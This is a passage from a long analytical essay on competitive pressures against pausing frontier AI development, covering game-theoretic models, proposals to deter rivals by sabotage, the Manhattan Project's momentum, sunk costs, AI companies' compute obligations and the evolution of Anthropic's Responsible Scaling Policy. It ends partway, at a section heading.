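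That last case is close to a stag hunt. The payoffs are those each government perceives, so evidence that hurrying is dangerous could make an agreement possible. The evidence would have to convince both governments, since one that alone believes in the danger still faces a rival that wants to win.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a harsher game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but if they play only once, they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, preemptive strikes or repeated play makes the outcome worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually punish cheating, which gives them more reason to cooperate. In Root's model, the two countries can avoid sabotaging each other only when he adds shared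 dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

### How often fear alone has started a war

If the theory described a common danger, there should be many preemptive wars. Dan Reiter's 1995 article "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" classed only three of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even in these he found other motives. A historian who thinks Germany mainly feared Russia's future strength might not count the First World War as preemptive.

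Reiter's explanation is that striking first is politically very damaging, because a government that attacks looks like the aggressor and may lose allies and support at home. In the model, this damage raises *a* and therefore the trigger. It seems to have done so for the governments that wanted to look like defenders in 1914.

Robert Powell gave another reason in 1989, using formal models to show that an advantage in striking first need not make a crisis unstable, because a frightened government can also back down. It strikes only if conceding looks worse than striking first. If it would lose 4 units by conceding and 6 by striking first, it will never strike, however sure it is that an attack is coming.

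Reiter's count is strong evidence against assuming that every tense crisis is about to lead to war, but it is less reassuring about AI. The political backlash that deters a government from attacking first hardly applies to a company that keeps a training run going. Nobody calls the company an aggressor, so its *a* may be close to zero. Rivals could therefore fail to stop for the reasons Schelling described, even though the same fears have rarely led states into war.

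### Making a promise to pause believable

In 1997 James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, distinguished two ways leaders make their intentions credible. A leader can tie his hands by arranging to be worse off later if he goes back on his word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish him for abandoning. Or he can sink costs by accepting a loss now that a bluffer would not accept. Fearon was writing about threats to fight, but a promise to stop raises the same problem of credibility.

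Germany's promise in 1914 to stay out of France until Monday evening required no sacrifice from its army and left Germany free to break it. France did make a sacrifice when it pulled its troops back from the border. India made enormous sacrifices to keep its army mobilized in 2002, but it could still send the troops home.

An AI company could commit itself to a pause by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for resuming early, or by giving an outside body the power to stop its training runs. Take the company with *a* = 6 and *b* = 30, which resumes training as soon as it sees more than a 20 percent chance that its rivals are cheating. A penalty of 12 raises the cost of resuming to 18 and the threshold to 60 percent. Its rivals then know that it can tolerate considerable doubt about them without resuming.

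The company could instead sink costs by leaving expensive chips idle for a month. Its rivals might conclude that it was serious and feel safer about pausing themselves. But the money is gone whatever the company does next, so its own trigger is still 0.2 and it is as tempted to resume as before. Giving up the chips altogether would be more convincing, because if the company needed half a year to replace them, it could not quickly break its promise.

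Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands with public commitments, but that this also makes war more likely, because two leaders who have both done so cannot easily back down. A company that ties its hands risks having to keep its promise after others have broken theirs. Companies protect themselves with escape clauses, but a clause that lets the company decide for itself when its rivals have defected makes the promise much weaker. So does the freedom to rewrite the promise, which Anthropic used when it withdrew a pledge to pause. Even a promise with real penalties needs verification, because penalties don't deter cheating that goes undetected.

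### Is the danger in the speed or in the uncertainty?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on how exposed a country would be if it stopped and its rival reached AGI first, and on whether going faster would help.

Sarah Kreps starts from Jervis's work. States can count missiles, but AI progress is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters, and outsiders find it hard to tell defensive from offensive work. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to assume the worst. She therefore argues that moving quickly could be safer, provided governments can watch each other's progress through published test results and records of computing power. AGI might then help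 leaders foresee how a crisis could escalate.

Her argument depends heavily on that condition. She concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while another stays secret, which is another prisoner's dilemma. Speed without openness would shorten the uncertain period but give everyone less time to correct mistakes.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem. Nuclear deterrence became stable only after years of theory, diplomacy and near misses, whereas positions in AI can change in weeks. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. He also points out that in 2025 the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if others did. In a stag hunt, this would be like each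 hunter announcing that he will leave when he sees another leave.

In his own chapter, Fearon argues in effect that *b* is much smaller than people fear. Even a country with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power, because it would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, in an operation it could never test. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, the United States and China could each survive coming second in AI.

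This is probably the best argument against panic in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, though it applies only to states with well-protected nuclear forces, not to a company that fears losing its customers or a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon also accepts that better AI could increase each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis, and that rushing to restore deterrence would be risky.

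Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, replies that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. He considers preventive attack, meant to halt or delay a rival's progress, the most relevant path from an AI race to war. Such an attack is not inevitable, since China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy and apply their work. China would then lose little by conceding the race, and Powell's reasoning suggests that it would have little cause to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its military power, but adds that the companies and their investors have strong incentives to oversell it.

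A leading country can also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states, so that they have less reason to take extreme preventive action. Mueller is cautious about such efforts because rivals look for whatever confirms their suspicions and believe actions before words, so a country that races hard will struggle to seem harmless. Slowing down may not change their minds much either. He thinks promises work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides comply, which leaves less to gain by cheating.

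### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) do not think reassurance will be enough. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they reject a voluntary moratorium under which the major powers would pause once a model crossed a dangerous threshold. They argue that the armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on developing.

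They propose that states instead deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would wreck the project. They could begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centers away from cities, and use the threat to obtain inspections.

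In the model, the threat would lower the payoff from racing and make stopping less dangerous. A government that paused could expect to cripple a rival that did not, so its *b* would fall. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual sabotage a possible default if nobody agrees on anything better. It cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programs. These precedents are mixed, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

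The most detailed criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors stopping the development of superintelligence altogether. *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first is a line that rivals can see and nobody can get around. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI objects that by then there may be little time to respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. AI systems already do a growing share of this research, so a foreign government would struggle to tell when human contributions no longer mattered.

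Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts the nuclear comparison, partly because nuclear deterrence has much clearer red lines. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to observe a rival's progress reliably. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, but a state needs some of the information that inspections would provide before it can make a believable threat. MIRI calls this circular, and the only way out it sees is to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which would be much closer to blackmail.

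Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If saboteurs corrupt a training run, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but did not stop them, though the games were few and the players were already interested in the subject. If sabotage only causes delay, a government that paused would still be exposed, and an effective deterrent would have to include attacks on targets other than AI.

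The threat could also weaken with time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that better monitoring and security may make AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly. Deterrence would then rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Like Germany's generals, a government that expected this would have reason to hurry, because its ability to sabotage would be shrinking. The proposal would thus add the option of an early first strike on data centers to a contest that already rewarded haste. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability would require both sides to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and nothing guarantees that they would keep both for long.

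Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts their framework. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so it is better to set rules for sabotage. This is a reasonable answer to people who object to the threats themselves, but it does not show that states would follow the rules, and it leaves the uncertainty over when to strike. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also questions the premise, citing the proposal as a prime example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

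Some of the alternatives try to make coming second less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, borrow from the Cold War practice of building forces that could survive a first strike. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks without slowing its progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. MIRI keeps the threats but would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Rivals can see a chip factory or a large data center more easily than an algorithm, and a state that crossed the threshold would still be far from superintelligence. However, countries would also have to give up some useful AI.

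## Sunk costs and momentum: the Manhattan Project and the AI build-out

Fear of a rival can keep a program going, but a program can also continue after the rival is defeated. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because physicists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was far from having one. The work continued, and the first test took place in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

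Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Manhattan Project's last year raises a different worry, that a program may continue after that fear has gone.

### A rival that had already dropped out

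The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Most of the money went to factories: the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium and the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received only a few percent.

Germany had largely given up hope of building a bomb before 1943, according to the Nuclear Museum, and it never turned its research into an industrial program. The Americans did not know this, and they continued to fear that Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner working for the Nazis, would succeed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence team called the Alsos Mission into Europe to find out how far the German work had gone.

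In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg and found papers that settled most of the question. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific head, who later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. The Americans had spent almost two years racing to build a bomb before Germany, which had already given up trying.

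Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and is usually described as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote four decades later, he recalls that his doubts began in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

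Rotblat also asked why others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that saying so would hurt their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work. His ranking is only an informed impression, based on conversations, many of them held long after Hiroshima.

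Few of Rotblat's colleagues probably knew why he left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that the agents had invented much of it, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He and his superior, James Chadwick, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. So the one person who acted on the news from Germany could not use it to persuade anyone else.

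Many of the scientists had joined the project because of the German threat, but officials never thought of the bomb only as a weapon against Germany. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in the Pacific. When the Strasbourg papers removed the German threat as a reason for building the bomb, officials still had the war against Japan as a reason to continue.

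The Manhattan Project's leaders also had to account for the money. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the American war economy, warned President Franklin Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no guarantee of a result, and that a failure would bring relentless investigation. He suggested a review by scientists with no connection to the project. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, responded by showing Roosevelt a list of eminent physicists already working on it, including four Nobel Prize winners, but these were the people whose judgment Byrnes wanted checked.

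### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The best-known protests came in the summer of 1945 from the project's Chicago laboratory, whose main work was largely finished. In a June report to the government, a committee under the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons and start an arms race, since other countries would soon build their own bombs. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. Days later, four of the project's leading scientists, including Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

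Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped start the American program in 1939 by getting Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt, then petitioned the new president, Harry Truman. His petition of 17 July 1945, which carried 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Groves held it up in official channels. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, and Truman probably did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

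Neither group asked the government to stop building the bomb. Most of the signatories had worked on it for years, and by the time they organized, the only open question was what to do with the finished weapon. Their request was similar to asking an AI company to withhold a completed model. Szilard also had to send his request through the office of Groves, who ran the project, and this gave Groves the chance to delay it until it was nearly useless.

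### Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

A sunk cost is money or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Economists advise ignoring it, because it is the same whatever one decides next. People often find this hard, but it is also easy to accuse them unfairly of failing to do it.

Suppose a training run will cost $1 billion and the resulting model will earn $500 million. No company should start it. But once a company has spent $800 million, it should finish, because spending another $200 million will earn it $500 million. Now suppose tests reveal a danger, and the company estimates the expected harm at $400 million. The remaining spending and the expected harm total $600 million, which is more than the model will earn, so the company should stop. It should ignore the $800 million in both decisions because that money has already been spent.

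The Manhattan Project was in a similar position at the end of 1944. Its main plants were finished or nearly so, and the country was still at war with Japan. An official who ignored past spending might well have continued too. Byrnes's warning about investigations is better evidence of pressure from past spending, since it gave officials a personal reason to want a result, though it does not show that they would otherwise have stopped.

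The organizational psychologist Barry Staw tested this kind of pressure in an experiment published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive $10 million for research and development. The other half read that a predecessor had made the choice. All of them then saw results showing that the chosen division had done either well or badly in the following years. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

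Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million on average, including about $9.4 million from students who had inherited the same bad results from a predecessor. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing course when they feel responsible for it, because they want to show that they were right. He called this escalation of commitment.

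Later research supports the general tendency better than it supports this experiment. A 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of studies, by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that people were more likely to persist when they had made the first decision themselves and when they had already spent more. But *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated experiments, lists two newer attempts to replicate Staw's work, and classes the one by Białek and colleagues in 2021 as a failure and the one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022 as mixed. Staw's students also had no money or reputation at stake, whereas a chief executive who has promised investors a new model has both.

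If responsibility has this effect, the person who launched a training run is poorly placed to decide whether to stop it. Byrnes was right to ask for outside reviewers. Staw and Itamar Simonson later tested other remedies and found some support for setting in advance the minimum result that would justify continuing, and for judging managers on how they made decisions rather than on the outcomes. A threshold for an AI model applies the first of these two remedies, provided the people who set it cannot quietly move it.

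Outsiders can sometimes stop a program that its owners will not. Staw and Jerry Ross studied the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island. Its owner expected in the 1960s that it would cost about $75 million, but kept building as the cost rose to more than $5 billion. The county refused to take part in any evacuation plan, and in 1989 New York State agreed to take over the completed plant and close it. The plant never sold power commercially, and the owner's customers paid for much of the loss. The county and the state had not chosen to build Shoreham, so they had no earlier decision to defend.

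### What the AI companies owe

AI companies have promised far more money for future computing than they have spent so far. In an amended filing of 10 November 2026 for its public share offering, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026.

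Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four quarters at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the year's obligations. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it would not run out of money soon, but it needs to grow.

The total overstates how firmly Anthropic is committed. When it stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion was in agreements that could still be terminated or that depended on unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). For example, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the price of the SpaceX contract at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on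 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore get out of a contract worth nearly $45 billion for about $3.75 billion.

Other contracts are much stricter. Under "take-or-pay" terms, the customer pays for a minimum amount of computing even if it leaves the machines idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft on these terms, though Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity.

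Anthropic's own customers have made few such promises. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company had to arrange capacity years before it knew how much revenue it would bring in. If it bought too little, customers would go to competitors, and if it bought too much, it might be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile of expected growth.

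Take-or-pay contracts differ from sunk costs because the company has not yet paid the money. Like sunk costs, though, they have no bearing on whether a given training run should proceed, because the company owes the cloud provider the same sum whether the chips train a model, serve customers or sit idle.

Anthropic needs income to pay for its contracts, and it told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A halt that did not reduce sales would not make the contracts harder to pay for, but one that drove customers to a rival could be disastrous because the company has large fixed bills.

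OpenAI has less room for a mistake of this kind. It told investors in February 2026 that its computing would cost around $600 billion, and a July presentation raised the projection to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These are forecasts, and OpenAI may be able to cut some of the spending. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Its quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, against Anthropic's $567 million, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

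OpenAI's revenue had also stopped growing. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes press reports that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's target. OpenAI was having trouble raising another $20 billion, even after lowering the valuation it asked for. It still had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at the rate it expects to spend. The company did pause some training for safety reasons in 2026, so these pressures did not rule out a halt, but they probably make a long one harder to defend to investors.

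Many people outside the companies also have money at stake. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 8 percent, partly because of a Senate hearing with its chief executive the day before. South Korea's main share index lost 5.2 percent, according to *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), a news digest from Ghosts in the Machine.

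A government considering a halt would have to expect something similar, and it would affect pension savers as well as the companies. But investors were reacting that day to weak sales at one company. Forlini notes that shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, hardly moved. A short halt to training that left existing products on sale might alarm investors much less, particularly if it applied to every developer.

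### What idle chips cost

The direct cost of stopping a run is easier to estimate. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $35,000 each would cost $3.5 billion. Chips wear out and newer ones outperform them, so a company might write them off over three to four years. The cluster would then lose between $2.4 million and $3.2 million in value every day. At $3 million a day, two idle weeks would cost $42 million.

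Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so it would take in $42 million in less than six hours. OpenAI, at $50 billion a year, would need a little over seven hours. Buildings, network and staff would add to the cost, perhaps doubling it, but the company would save a few million dollars on electricity.

A company that stopped more of its work would waste more. The table uses the SpaceX price and the $9.7 billion that Kahn says Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026.

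| Idle for two weeks | Value wasted | Share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips at $35,000 each | $42 million | 0.25% |
| All the capacity rented from SpaceX | about $575 million | 3.4% |
| All research computing, at the rate of early 2026 | about $750 million | 4.4% |

These sums represent lost work rather than extra spending, since the company has already bought the chips or must pay the rent anyway. It can avoid much of this loss by using the chips for other work. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Chips freed from training could have served customers and replaced some of these expensive rentals. Dean and Larsen recommend this kind of reallocation, and it could offset part of the cost of the halt at a company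 short of capacity.

It would help less at a company with too few customers. OpenAI's flat revenue suggests that the company could not immediately sell much more computing, though it could cut its prices. Engineers would also need time to move machines from one kind of work to the other.

Delaying the next product is likely to cost more than leaving the chips idle. Two weeks' revenue for Anthropic at the third-quarter rate is about $2.6 billion. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $260 million, six times as much as the idle cluster. If customers left for a rival in the meantime and did not return, the loss would continue after training resumed.

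All these costs grow the longer a halt lasts. After a year, the idle cluster would have lost $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion in value, and rivals might have released several new models. A company could treat a two-week halt as an ordinary business expense, but it would need a plan for its chips and customers before stopping for a year.

### Delays for other reasons

Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, all delayed models in 2026, reportedly for commercial or technical reasons. Their investors and contracts did not force them to release on schedule. The German railway planners of 1914 had far less freedom. A late model mostly delays its revenue, and the company keeps everything it has built.

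The delays are weaker evidence that a company would stop at a safety threshold. A company that holds back a model to improve it is still trying to win, and it keeps using its chips and researchers. At a safety threshold, it might have to give up a model that was ready to sell, without getting a better product by waiting.

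## Anthropic: a pledge to pause, its withdrawal, and a delayed training run

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run because it wanted better safeguards first. Nine months earlier it had withdrawn a promise to delay training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The promise was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company published the policy in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times.

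### What the 2023 policy promised

The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Models with more dangerous abilities needed a higher level, with stricter measures against misuse and theft of their weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

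This implied a pause if the next model would need safeguards that did not exist yet. Anthropic could not train the model until they did, however long that took and whatever its rivals were doing. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, described the policy in these terms in an October 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that the policy stated in advance what would make a company stop and what would let it resume.

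The original policy also called for tests that would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level, with a safety margin of six times the model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in method). A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not yet predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the next version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure.

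The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how the commitment changed. The table lists the changes that matter most for a halt.

| Version | In force from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps that commitment; drops the sixfold margin; allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
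| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below it |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the list of attackers that the third level of security must withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to stop regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the company's outside trustees request an external review |
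| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

Some of these changes came close to the time when the old wording would have mattered. Version 2.2 dropped the requirement that the third level of security stop sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic activated that level for the first time the same month. It explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, so a few employees able to steal a model made little difference. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the requirement or making it easier to meet. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before replacing the whole policy,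 the company announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding. Once AI can automate AI research, for example, the policy recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not steal its models and do catastrophic harm with them. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

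Two new kinds of document are meant to keep up the pressure. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals, which it grades itself on and does not regard as hard commitments. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

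The roadmap has had some effect. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal in October, almost three months early. But the policy would not have stopped its next training run if it had missed the deadline.

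An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to pause. Anthropic says it will delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to try to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

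In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. For cases the appendix does not cover, the policy says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing". A company would be most tempted to continue with such a rival close behind, and the 2023 commitment had covered that case too.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and in Washington competitiveness had taken priority over safety. Third, Anthropic doubted that any company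 acting alone could meet the requirements for the highest levels. A RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible."

The first reason explains why thresholds did little to persuade other companies, but it did not force Anthropic to drop the pause, because the company had assumed the worst and added the safeguards when a result was unclear. The third reason matters more, because a promise to wait for impossible security could have committed Anthropic to stopping indefinitely. Version 3.4 argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

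RogerDearnaley puts numbers on this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic stopping alone would lower the odds of a good outcome.

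The conclusion depends on how likely rivals are to follow. Suppose a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 percent. If rivals follow with probability *q*, stopping gives an average chance of 0.6 + 0.3*q*, which exceeds 0.8 only when *q* is above two thirds. But a short pause does much less harm if nobody follows, because the company keeps most of its lead. If the chance then falls only to 78 percent, the pause is worthwhile when *q* exceeds one sixth.

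Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports dropping an open-ended promise much better than it supports making no promise when a rival is close. The company could have committed to pausing for a limited time, say six weeks, whenever a model became too capable for its safeguards. Its behavior in November suggests it could have managed such a pause.

Anthropic calls its strategy a "Race to the Top," in which its good example pulls other companies toward safer practices. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it also pulls them toward superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate." If he is right, the world loses less when Anthropic falls behind. If its rivals offered a 75 percent chance instead of 60, an open-ended pause would be worthwhile once *q* passed one third. The answer depends heavily on how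 much better than its competitors Anthropic thinks it is, and the company has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

### A threshold crossed in a securities filing

Anthropic could now cross the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. One is by building models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

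On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier it had said, though without certainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined unpublished company data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. By METR's calculation, the data implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, almost exactly at the threshold.

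Crossing the threshold did not automatically lead to a halt. Under the policy, it triggers the company's own planned measures and the rule on outside review. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications." Its promise to delay when in the lead probably did not apply, since the promise requires clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Anthropic also conceded in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A company that learns only afterward that it has crossed a threshold cannot stop at that threshold. The 2023 margin was meant to prevent this, but Anthropic never found a reliable way to measure it.

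### The delayed run

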